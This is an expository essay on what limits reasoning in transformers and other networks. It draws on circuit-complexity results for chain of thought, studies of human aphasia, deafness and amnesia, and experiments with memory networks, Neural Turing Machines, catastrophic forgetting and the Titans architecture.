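### A fixed number of rounds

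Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text uses attention to gather information from earlier positions, then does a small calculation on the result. All positions do this at once, which makes transformers fast to train on many chips. But the number of layers is fixed, so a model with 100 layers has 100 rounds of computation to produce the next token, however long the question is.

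Computing the parity of a string of bits, which is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s, shows why rounds matter. A person can read the string 10110010 from left to right and keep a running answer, 1 for odd and 0 for even, that flips at every 1. The running answer goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and it ends at 0 because the number of 1s is even. This takes eight steps, and each depends on the one before.

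Several people working at once could finish sooner. They would split the string into the pairs 10, 11, 00 and 10, whose parities are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Combining these in pairs gives 1 and 1, whose parity is 0. Three rounds are enough for eight bits, but a string of a million bits needs 20. If a machine can combine only two things at a time and has a fixed number of rounds, some strings will be too long for it.

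A transformer can combine more than two items at a time, because one position can attend to all earlier positions at once. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth with a polynomial number of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1.

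Parity is in TC⁰. For eight bits, a circuit can test in parallel whether the number of 1s is exactly 1, 3, 5 or 7, and output "odd" if any test succeeds. Longer strings need more gates but the same number of layers.

Counting works here because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Suppose instead that someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups two at a time. A swap moves the ball only if the ball is under one of those two cups at the time, so you need to know the order of the swaps, not just a tally of them, to work out where the ball ends up. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that tracking a ball under five cups is as hard as simulating any finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states. Most believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do it for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

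Merrill and Sabharwal list harder problems that a transformer of this kind can't solve exactly at every length if some widely believed but unproved conjectures hold. These include solving systems of linear equations, planning, and deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. They call this limit the parallelism tradeoff and suspect that it applies to any design as parallel as the transformer. Developers chose transformers partly because they run in parallel, so scaling them up may not remove the weakness. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest, without evidence, that the limit could help if it steers training towards useful solutions.

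### What written steps add

The 2022 proof doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output. In the cup example, such a model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each new token then depends only on the token before it and on one swap, which a few layers can easily compute.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate tokens it writes. For an input of 1,000 tokens, writing about ten, roughly the logarithm of the input length, helps very little. Writing about 1,000 lets the model simulate any finite automaton, and so follow the cups. If the number of written tokens can grow as a fixed power of the input length, such as its square (a million tokens here), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time,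 including systems of linear equations.

Ten tokens add so little because there are few possible chains of that length, only 1,024 if each token is one of two symbols. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this to prove that a chain of logarithmic length keeps the computation within TC⁰, since a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel with only two more layers.

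For longer chains, the proof has the model imitate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The model writes one token for each step of the machine, and these tokens keep track of the machine's state and the contents of its tape (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can therefore carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related proof by Li and colleagues that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve inherently serial problems, which would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew.

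*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the allowance for writing to a slightly higher power, such as from n to n^1.01, always brings new problems within reach. This holds for any reasonable allowance at least as long as the input. The proof starts from a weaker fact, which follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's results, that raising an allowance to its ninth power always helps. It then shows that if one small increase added nothing, the next would add nothing either, and so on up to the ninth power, which contradicts the weaker fact.

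So if a model has to answer at once, the number of rounds is a bottleneck in the strict sense for problems that are serial enough. More knowledge or a longer context window would not remove this limit. Written steps can in principle fully substitute for the missing rounds, but Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Experiments are needed to show how much a realistic number of steps helps trained models.

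### How much a machine has to store

Written tokens also hold intermediate results, so they serve as memory. The standard way to sort problems by the memory they need is the Chomsky hierarchy. In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky classified grammars by the kinds of rules they use, and each class matches a kind of machine.

| Class | Storage the machine needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Parity, or the ball under five cups |
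| Context-free | A stack, where only the top item is in reach | Checking that nested brackets of several kinds match |
| Context-sensitive | Working space in proportion to the input | Checking that the second half of a text repeats the first |
| Recursively enumerable | An endless tape | Confirming that a given program eventually stops |

Checking whether brackets balance can require more than a fixed amount of storage. Suppose a machine has ten bits of storage and so 1,024 possible states. After reading a run of opening brackets, it has to be in a different state for each possible number of them. If it were in the same state after 5 opening brackets as after 9, it would give the same verdict when 5 closing brackets followed, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. With up to 1,024 opening brackets there are 1,025 possible counts, including zero, so two of them must share a state and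 the machine must make a mistake on some input. Better training can't help, because this is true for every setting of the machine. The same reasoning underlies the claim by Mikolov and colleagues that a machine with a fixed number of states can't copy sequences in general.

Strictly speaking, every laptop is also a machine with a fixed number of states, but this is rarely treated as a problem. In practice, how fast the need for storage grows with the input matters more. One theory that *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) examines is based on how much information about the first part of an input has to reach the second part. Parity needs only one bit, however long the input. Finding out which of two candidates got more votes requires a running count, which takes about 20 bits for a million votes. Copying the input requires passing on everything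 in the first part.

Transformers fit the hierarchy badly. In a single pass they can find the majority, which no finite automaton can do, but they probably can't follow the cups through any number of swaps, which a finite automaton can do with five states. The model can reread the whole input in its context window, so a single pass is limited more by the number of rounds of computation than by storage. Merrill and Sabharwal place transformers that write about as many steps as there are input tokens somewhere between the regular and the context-sensitive languages.

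These results concern storage during one problem. A Turing machine is a small controller attached to an external memory, so a model that can reliably write to and read from a large store has, in theory, all the storage it needs. Delétang and colleagues have tested networks with added stacks and tapes. But in the theory, each problem starts with a clean tape. The hierarchy doesn't cover how an assistant decides on Monday what is worth keeping, before it knows what it will be asked on Friday.

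### Training and everyday tasks

Theorists who prove that a transformer can do something usually choose the weights by hand, and training may never find those weights. Altabaa and colleagues collected predictions from seven theories about which tasks should be easy or hard for transformers. They compared these with the performance of large language models and of small transformers trained on each task. Predictions that a task was hard held up much better than predictions that it was easy. For example, threshold circuits can solve parity with a fixed number of layers, yet the transformers trained on parity could not fit even their training examples. Several of the theories had predicted failure because they implied that a transformer can't represent parity at all, but the experiments pointed to an obstacle in training instead.

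Some of the predicted failures didn't happen. Under theories in which each attention head reads a single position, transformers can't find a majority, but they learned to do so and then managed longer strings than they had trained on. Small transformers also learned to follow a chain of look-ups through the input, a task that another theory had classed as hard. Altabaa and colleagues concluded that none of the seven theories explains the whole pattern. Multiplying 4,817 by 6,293 shows the same gap between what a transformer could compute and what it learns in training. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply, so no known limit prevents a transformer from doing it in one pass, but a given model may not have learned how.

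The impossibility results are weak in a different way, because they apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short, and that their limits concern exact answers. Brackets nested to a bounded depth are easy even under the most restrictive of the seven theories, and people rarely nest clauses more than three deep.

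A single pass can handle even the cup-swapping task. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a machine can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, just as with parity. A million swaps take 20 rounds, so at three layers a round, 60 layers would be enough. A single pass runs into trouble with tasks that have no such shortcut, where a thousand dependent steps take something like a thousand rounds. Tracing an arbitrary program by hand may be such a task. There is no theorem about how many steps of this kind a job such as accounting involves.

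## Evidence from human minds

Injury, deafness and ordinary differences between people sometimes separate abilities that normally develop together. One clear case of a man who can't follow a simple sentence but can still do long division is enough to show that long division doesn't depend on the language he lost. A hundred patients who had lost both abilities would be weaker evidence that one depends on the other, because a single large injury can destroy two neighbouring parts of the brain that do separate jobs.

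### Adults who lost their language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with aphasia from large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men still understood many single words but had lost most of their grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed, they did no better than chance.

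The men then did arithmetic that also depends on order and nesting. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the man and the lion changes the meaning. Anyone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences with reversible roles (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
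| The same in writing (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Only 7 of the men's 52 mistakes on the bracket problems came from working left to right. They don't seem to have calculated in number words either. S.A. could match a spoken number between 20 and 100 to the right numeral less than half the time, yet solved 19 of 20 multiplications. But the men worked in numerals and could write down intermediate steps, so they did have a notation.

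*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews other people with severe aphasia who could still reason logically, work out causes, plan, and understand what someone else believes. It also reviews brain imaging of healthy people. Researchers first find the areas that respond more to language than to a similar-looking control, such as lists of made-up words, then scan those areas during other tasks. This language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, hold things in working memory, read computer code or think about other people's minds, which rely on other networks.

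Fluent language also doesn't guarantee strong reasoning. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities of varying degrees, but their vocabulary and grammar are close to typical.

These cases don't show that aphasia usually spares calculation. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) describes a group where four people handled numbers well, two with severe difficulties could barely do so, and most fell in between. Fedorenko and colleagues would attribute much of the difficulty to injuries that extend beyond the language areas, but the group results can't distinguish that explanation from a real dependence of calculation on language.

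The deeper disagreement is over what counts as language. Watumull (2024) argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, that language creates thoughts and that its main use is communicating with oneself. If "language" means a general capacity to build nested structures, the aphasia cases provide little evidence about whether thought depends on it. Varley and colleagues write that their results could mean either that arithmetic and grammar have separate machinery, or that they share one mechanism that is still available for arithmetic after the injury has cut it off from words. Either way, the ability to understand and produce sentences was not limiting these men's arithmetic.

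### People who met language late

The three men had used language for decades before they lost it, so their cases can't show whether people need language to develop other abilities. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn arithmetic. Studying deaf children comes closer to an experiment on this question. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, very few of whom know a sign language when the child is born, and many of these children go for years without a language they can take in.

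Most of the research concerns false belief. In the classic test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. To predict that Maxi will look in the first cupboard, a child has to distinguish what Maxi believes from what is true. Hearing children usually begin to pass at around four.

Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s. When a school in Managua brought deaf children together, they invented a sign language in the playground, and each new group of pupils enriched it (Begby 2023, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*). Within one small country, researchers can therefore compare deaf people who encountered the language at different ages, or at different stages of its growth, with others who never encountered it.

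Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 signers aged 7 to 39. Ten of the 11 who had begun signing by the age of ten passed a picture test of false belief, compared with 4 of the 11 who began later. The average scores were 1.81 and 0.73 out of 2, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Years of signing didn't predict success. The late learners did much better when they retold a silent cartoon about a man tempted to keep a lost bundle of money. They mentioned 5.6 of eight mental states on average, against 6.5 for the early learners, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The late learners tended to leave out deception and ignorance, the two states closest to false belief. The age limit wasn't absolute, since one person who had started signing at 29 passed the test and mentioned all eight states.

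A late learner might fail a false-belief test because the instructions are hard to follow. To rule this out, Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, used a test with almost no language. The participant chose the best of three plates holding one, two and four cookies, then discovered that the four were fake. A newcomer entered, and the participant earned money for predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. Four deaf adults who communicated only through gestures made up at home all wrongly predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies instead of the four fake ones. Yet they did as well as the other groups in the study at working out what another person could see.

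Three of six first-generation Nicaraguan signers passed the cookie task, as did only four of eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish all their lives but had little or no schooling. Having a language from birth therefore didn't guarantee success, and schooling may explain part of the difference that researchers credit to language.

Tracking the same people over time is more informative than comparing different people. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) followed signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and, despite long experience of other people, failed a false-belief test that required little language. Those whose language grew in that time also improved on the test.

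Delays in understanding other minds can be milder when children are exposed to a full sign language sooner. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, studied 33 children fluent in American Sign Language, 12 of whom were first exposed to it up to seven years late. The delayed group scored 75% on signed questions about other minds, against 83% for the others. After adjusting for age, each extra standard deviation of delay was associated with a score about half a standard deviation lower. The two groups did equally well on the false-belief questions in that test and had similar spatial working memory. In the delayed children, a brain region that normally specialises in thinking about other minds also responded strongly to other facts about people. The researchers found no such difference in adults,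 which suggests that children can catch up.

Begby doubts that any of these people are as poor at understanding others as the tests imply. Deaf adults who use home-made gestures check that the other person is looking, and repeat or change a gesture that isn't understood. It is hard to see how they could do this without some sense of what the other person knows. His objection is stronger against the claim that they can't understand minds at all than against the narrower claim that they have trouble predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will do.

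On that narrower claim, language seems to act as a bottleneck. Years of watching people led to little progress, and the progress that did occur accompanied new words for thinking and knowing. This effect is hard to generalise to all reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people deprived of language in childhood still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning come late. They see language mainly as a source of information about the world, and a machine that has read trillions of tokens has already received plenty of that information.

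### People without memory for events

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a man with severe epilepsy. The patient, Henry Molaison, was known as H.M. until his death in 2008. The operation reduced his seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of what happened to him. He forgot conversations soon after they ended.

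His other abilities survived surprisingly well. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could keep the number 584 in mind for a quarter of an hour by constantly working over its digits, but he forgot both the number and the effort as soon as his attention moved on. Over three days he also got better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Working memory, memory for events and the learning of skills are therefore at least partly separate.

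A motorcyclist known as K.C. had a similar pattern after a 1981 accident, although his injuries were more widespread. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he lost nearly all of his hippocampus but kept his general intellect, language, working memory and most of the facts he had learned before the crash.

Both men had grown up with normal memories, so they could have acquired their knowledge in those years. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged in childhood, in at least one case at birth. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (2020) reports that their hippocampi were 43% to 61% of normal size and that the surrounding cortex appeared unharmed. They had great difficulty remembering events. Yet by their teens or early twenties they had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, according to *Slowly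 learned but not forgotten* (2025).

One of the three, known as Jon, attended an ordinary school until he was 18. As an adult he had a verbal IQ of 108 and normal language. He did very badly at recalling things unaided, but could recognise some things he had seen before. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* notes that Jon found it hard to hold a job and worked as a gardener's assistant.

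Researchers still dispute how far general knowledge can grow without memory for events. The three patients may have kept some working hippocampal tissue, though some researchers think a volume loss of around 40% already means that almost all the neurons are gone. A boy known as C.C., who became amnesic at ten, was still learning new words far more slowly than normal five years later. His injury was wider than the three patients' injuries, so his age may not explain his slow learning. *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition* takes his modest progress as a sign that some learning can happen without any measurable memory for events.

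Whether their poor memory was a bottleneck depends on the task. The 1997 group still had normal scores on tests of knowledge and intelligence, but poor memory matters much more in everyday life. Children with this condition lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and can't give a reliable account of their day, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (2023). They depend heavily on relatives and teachers to remember things for them. Someone like Jon might learn accountancy from years of lessons and still be unable to say on Friday what a client had asked for on Monday.

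### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain why the brain has two kinds of lasting memory. The neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, learns slowly from many experiences and picks out what they have in common. The hippocampus can record a single experience quickly and keep it separate from similar ones. Later, perhaps during sleep, it replays the experience so the neocortex can learn it a little at a time, mixed in with older material.

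The reason for two stores is that general knowledge is stored in shared connections. Suppose a learner knows a lot about birds and fish and then meets a penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. If it changes its connections quickly to fit the penguin, it will also change what it believes about robins and salmon. If it sees the penguin now and then among many other animals, it can learn the exception and keep what it already knows. Artificial networks have the same problem, called catastrophic forgetting, which is why it was part of the original argument for two stores.

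The theory fits the children who learned facts slowly without a working hippocampus, since their neocortex could still learn from repetition. It fits K.C. less well. If the neocortex gradually takes over old memories, he should have kept his memories of childhood events. He kept facts, but could no longer relive personal events from any period of his life. His injury went well beyond the hippocampus, so his case isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the neocortex takes over facts more readily than events.

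The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly, too. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats to find particular flavours of food at particular places in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout, they could learn a new pair in one trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember the new pair. McClelland and others later revised the theory to allow for quick learning of things that fit what the learner already knows.

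This argument is the human evidence most likely to apply to machines, because it concerns any learner that keeps many facts in the same connections. It is weaker evidence that machines need the brain's solution, which may be only one of several. A computer can store exact records cheaply and search them, and its developers can keep mixing old data with new for as long as they can pay for the training.

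### Working memory and reasoning

Few injuries remove only reasoning, so the main evidence about it comes from comparing healthy people. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal tested reasoning and working memory in four groups of US Air Force recruits, 2,144 people in all. They estimated the correlation between the two underlying abilities at 0.80 to 0.90, which means the abilities share 64% to 81% of their variation (the square of the correlation). In their paper's title, they tentatively suggested that reasoning might be "little more than" working-memory capacity.

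The result depends partly on which tests count as working memory tests. In one common type, a person sees A = C + 3, C = B ÷ 3 and B = 6, one line at a time, and has to give the value of A. Holding the lines in mind is working memory, but putting them together looks a lot like reasoning. If working memory tests and reasoning tests share material, some of the correlation between them comes from that overlap.

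Later estimates were lower. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined 86 samples in 2005 and found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence, so working memory accounted for about 23% of the differences in intelligence between people. Critics replied that averaging over single tests understates the link, because each test also measures skills specific to it. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues used the same data to estimate the correlation between the underlying abilities and got 0.85. Michael Kane and colleagues looked at 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a typical correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. That is a close relationship, but it leaves about half of the differences in reasoning unexplained.

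In studies like these, general intelligence means the general factor. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and the same is true of almost all mental tests. Statisticians summarise this overlap as fully as they can with a single score per person, which often accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a broad set of tests. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with this score. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and a pattern puzzle 0.7, and the general factor is all they share, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The factor describes how people differ and doesn't show that the brain has one general ability, because the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, overlapping processes, or if abilities helped each other grow in childhood. The factor is also compatible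 with the aphasia cases, because an injury can damage one ability and spare another even if the two are correlated across healthy people. Machines' scores on the same tests need not be correlated.

A correlation can't show that working memory limits reasoning, because something else, such as attention or education, might improve both. A better test is to train working memory and see whether reasoning improves. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from such studies. People got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but their reasoning showed no convincing gain over comparison groups that had also done some kind of training. This counts against the idea that practice can improve reasoning by expanding working memory. Working memory could still limit reasoning, because practice may teach tricks for particular tasks without adding capacity.

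People can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, so small differences in capacity could easily matter. A language model with a large context window rarely runs out of room in this way, so the correlations found in people are a poor guide to why a model might lose track of an argument.

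## Experiments on memory

The organisers of the 2015 workshop suspected that machines reasoned badly mostly because they had poor memories. Between 2014 and 2016, several groups tested this by giving networks a memory and comparing them with networks that had none. Those networks are now obsolete, but all transformers still use their method of retrieving information.

### Memory networks, 2014–2015

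In 2014 Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes at Facebook designed the memory network, which stores each sentence of a story in a slot of its own. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, explain how it works and test it on simple stories. Here is one in the style of their second task:

- Mary is in the garden.
- Mary picked up the milk.
- Bob went to the office.
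- Question: where is the milk?

To store the story, the network turns each sentence into a list of numbers. It learns a list for every word in training, and a sentence's list is the sum of its words' lists. The network puts each sentence's list in the next empty slot and never overwrites it.

To answer, the network turns the question into a list of numbers too and scores it against every slot. It multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, so the score is high when both lists have large numbers in the same places. Training has adjusted the lists so that relevant sentences score well, and "Mary picked up the milk" scores highest. That sentence doesn't contain the answer, so the network scores all the slots again, this time against the question and the chosen sentence together. Because the query now includes Mary, "Mary is in the garden" scores highest. Finally, the network scores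 every word in its vocabulary against the question and both sentences, and answers "garden".

Each lookup is a "hop". If Mary had visited several rooms, the network would also have to identify her last visit, so the design includes extra inputs that mark which of two sentences is older.

Weston and colleagues wrote twenty kinds of question, the bAbI tasks, each meant to test one skill. A program simulates people who walk between rooms and pick up, drop and hand over objects, and it describes the events in a vocabulary of about 150 words. Some tasks require one, two or three facts from the story. Others cover counting, negation, pronouns, the order of events, simple deduction, relative size and position, finding a route, and why someone did something. Each task had 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and a system passed a task if it answered at least 95% of the test questions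 correctly.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the tasks. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was then a standard network for text. It reads word by word and must store everything it may use later in an internal state of fixed size.

| Task | LSTM | Original memory network | Extended memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Two supporting facts | 20 | 100 | 100 |
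| Three supporting facts | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Who or what stands in which relation | 61 | 71 | 100 |
| Counting | 49 | 68 | 85 |
| Relative position | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| Finding a route | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| Average of all twenty | 49 | 75 | 93 |

The LSTM passed none of the twenty tasks, the original memory network passed seven, and the extended one passed sixteen. Some of this gap may come from differences in training. Weston and colleagues labelled which sentences mattered for each question when they trained the memory networks, but gave the LSTM only the right answers. A conventional system without a learned memory, built on large amounts of hand-labelled language data, averaged 79%, slightly above the original memory network.

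The step from 75% to 93% is more informative, because both memory networks stored every sentence. The original network always made two hops, so it failed when a question needed three facts. In the extended network, the number of hops could vary. The original also ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?", and the extended network fixed this by using short runs of words. Most of the gain therefore came from using the memory better. Relative position and route-finding stayed unsolved even with 10,000 training examples. Weston and colleagues thought these tasks needed a general search procedure, which is a matter of reasoning.

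*End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) removed the original memory network's need for extra supervision. *Deep Learning for Sentiment Analysis* (2018) describes this version as applying attention to the stored sentences repeatedly. It reads a weighted sum of all the memory slots, whereas the original picked a single slot, so training can adjust every step using only the final answer.

### Neural Turing Machines, 2014–2016

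Memory networks stored every sentence unchanged. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) wanted a network that would also learn what to write to memory. They noted that computer programs depend on arithmetic and logic, branching, and writable memory, and that machine learning had largely neglected the last two.

The Neural Turing Machine has a controller, which is an ordinary network, and a memory, which is a table with N rows of M numbers. At each step the controller puts weights on the rows, reads a weighted blend of them, and writes to them in the same weighted way. The weights matter because a network learns by making small adjustments. A small adjustment can turn "mostly row 5" into "slightly less row 5", but it can't turn "read row 5" into "read row 6". The machine learned to copy sequences, sort them and recall associated items from examples alone. *A Critical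 Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) reports that it did much better than an LSTM on every task, and that the LSTM did poorly on inputs longer than its training examples.

The Differentiable Neural Computer followed in 2016. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) compared its design to that of a modern computer, which separates its processor from a memory that can grow. Wayne and Graves (2016) report in *Differentiable neural computers* that it answered questions about generated stories, family trees and a map of the London Underground, and solved a block puzzle.

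Neural Turing machines did not scale. *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (Aleš, 2016) reports accurate copies of sequences six times longer than those in training, but explains that the machines are hard to train because each step depends on a long chain of earlier ones. They also access the whole memory at every step, so a larger memory slows them down.

### Stacks, tapes and longer inputs

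A network that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to inputs longer than any it trained on. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) used longer inputs to test whether a network's type of storage limits what it can learn. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the storage they need. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols and test inputs up to 500. The table shows the percentage of correct symbols on the longer inputs for the best of ten runs. Guessing would score 50 on every task except sorting.

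| Task | Plain recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | 62 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 61 |
| Repeating a string | 50 | 53 | 100 | 53 | 58 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 53 | 100 | 54 | 56 |
| Binary multiplication | 50 | 53 | 59 | 52 | 53 |
| Sorting | 28 | 78 | 71 | 92 | 99 |

For most tasks the results match the theory. Reversing a string requires a stack, and Delétang and colleagues found that the network with a stack pushed each symbol onto it until the input ended, then popped them off in reverse order. Repeating a string requires access to the whole store, and only the network with a tape succeeded. Changing the storage raised scores from near chance to perfect, while more training data didn't help the other networks, even though they could fit the training examples perfectly. This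 is about as close as an experiment on memory gets to showing a bottleneck.

Sorting is an exception, since it mostly takes counting, which LSTMs and transformers can do. No network learned multiplication.

The transformer's failures are harder to interpret. Delétang and colleagues attribute them partly to its lack of an extendable memory, but their analysis also points to the numbers a transformer uses to mark each symbol's position. At position 150, the network receives position numbers it never saw in training, and its first layer produces values very different from those for short inputs. In the main experiments the transformers also couldn't read their own output, so they couldn't use it to store intermediate results.

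### How the transformer replaced the separate store

Google's 2017 transformer kept attention, the memory network's lookup method, but replaced the separate store with the text itself. Each token has one list of numbers to match against and another to read out, and each layer works much like a hop. In the milk story, one layer can connect "milk" with Mary, and a later layer can connect Mary with the garden.

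A transformer never changes the text it has read, so it lacks the writable memory of a Neural Turing Machine. Its main advantage is that it can work on all positions at once in training. A Neural Turing Machine can't, because it has to finish writing at one step before it can read at the next. Delétang and colleagues name this parallel processing as the reason transformers scale. It let developers train transformers on trillions of tokens, from which they learned far more than they would have gained from a better-organised memory. A transformer regains some ability to write when it produces a chain of thought, because the text it adds works as a tape it can write to but never erase.

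Long context windows take a lot of computation because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each layer, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Developers have found many ways to reduce this computation, but a context window still can't hold years of experience.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model can also store experience in its weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the ability to do the first.

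Training a network on a new task can make it fail an old one, even when it could do both. Suppose a toy network has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. The first task requires a + b to equal 2, and training settles on a = 1 and b = 1. A new task requires a to equal 3. Training on the new task alone changes a to 3 and leaves b at 1, so a + b is now 4 and the network gets the old task wrong. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would satisfy both tasks, but the new training didn't include the old task, so it didn't change b.

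Remedies fall into three families:

- Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new. In the toy case, training on both tasks together leads to a = 3 and b = −1. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) uses the bAbI tasks to study how much old material to include.
- Protecting important weights means charging a penalty for changing them. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds (λ/2) × F × (new value − old value)² to the loss for every weight, where F measures how much the old task depends on that weight. In the toy case, a might then stop at 2, which gets both tasks partly wrong.
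- Added capacity freezes the old weights and gives the new task its own. A third weight, c = 2, could be switched on only for the new task, so that a + c = 3. The network then grows with every task and has to know which task it is doing.

Replay is the most dependable method of preventing forgetting, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. It therefore suits a model that is updated every few months much better than an assistant that learns from day to day.

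Forgetting is still severe in language models. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after normal training, by 71% when they trained only a small add-on set of weights, and by 11% when the model had a large table of memory slots and they updated only the few most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts just as well with the memory slots. *Agent-Dice* (2026) combines weight updates in a way that favours what they have in common, and reports good results with little extra computation for agents that operate software.

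### Titans and Nested Learning

Google researchers have tried letting part of a model keep learning while it reads. Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni described a design called Titans at the end of 2024. Attention handles the recent text, and a small network, the memory, handles the rest. The model turns each token into a key k and a value v. It then checks how well the memory M predicts the value from the key, and changes the memory's weights:

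error = (M(k) − v)²

S = η × (previous S) − θ × (gradient of the error)

new M = (1 − α) × (old M) + S

Here θ sets the size of the steps, α sets how fast old content fades, and η carries some of each change over to the next few tokens, so that the memory also stores what follows a surprising passage. The gradient is large when the memory's prediction was far off, so new material changes the memory more than familiar material does. For example, if a memory has a single weight of 0, a key of 1 and a value of 4, with θ at 0.25 and α and η at 0, the gradient is −8 and the weight rises to 2. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is only −4 and the weight rises to 3.

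Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on BABILong, a benchmark that Yuri Kuratov and colleagues made in 2024 by scattering bAbI sentences through long passages from books. Kuratov's group had found that popular models effectively used only 10–20% of a long text. Titans beat much larger models, including GPT-4, and kept working on texts of up to ten million tokens. But the comparison favors Titans, which had trained on this kind of task, while the larger models had only seen examples in the prompt. Titans' memory also resets with each new text, so it is more a compressed context window than a form of continual learning.

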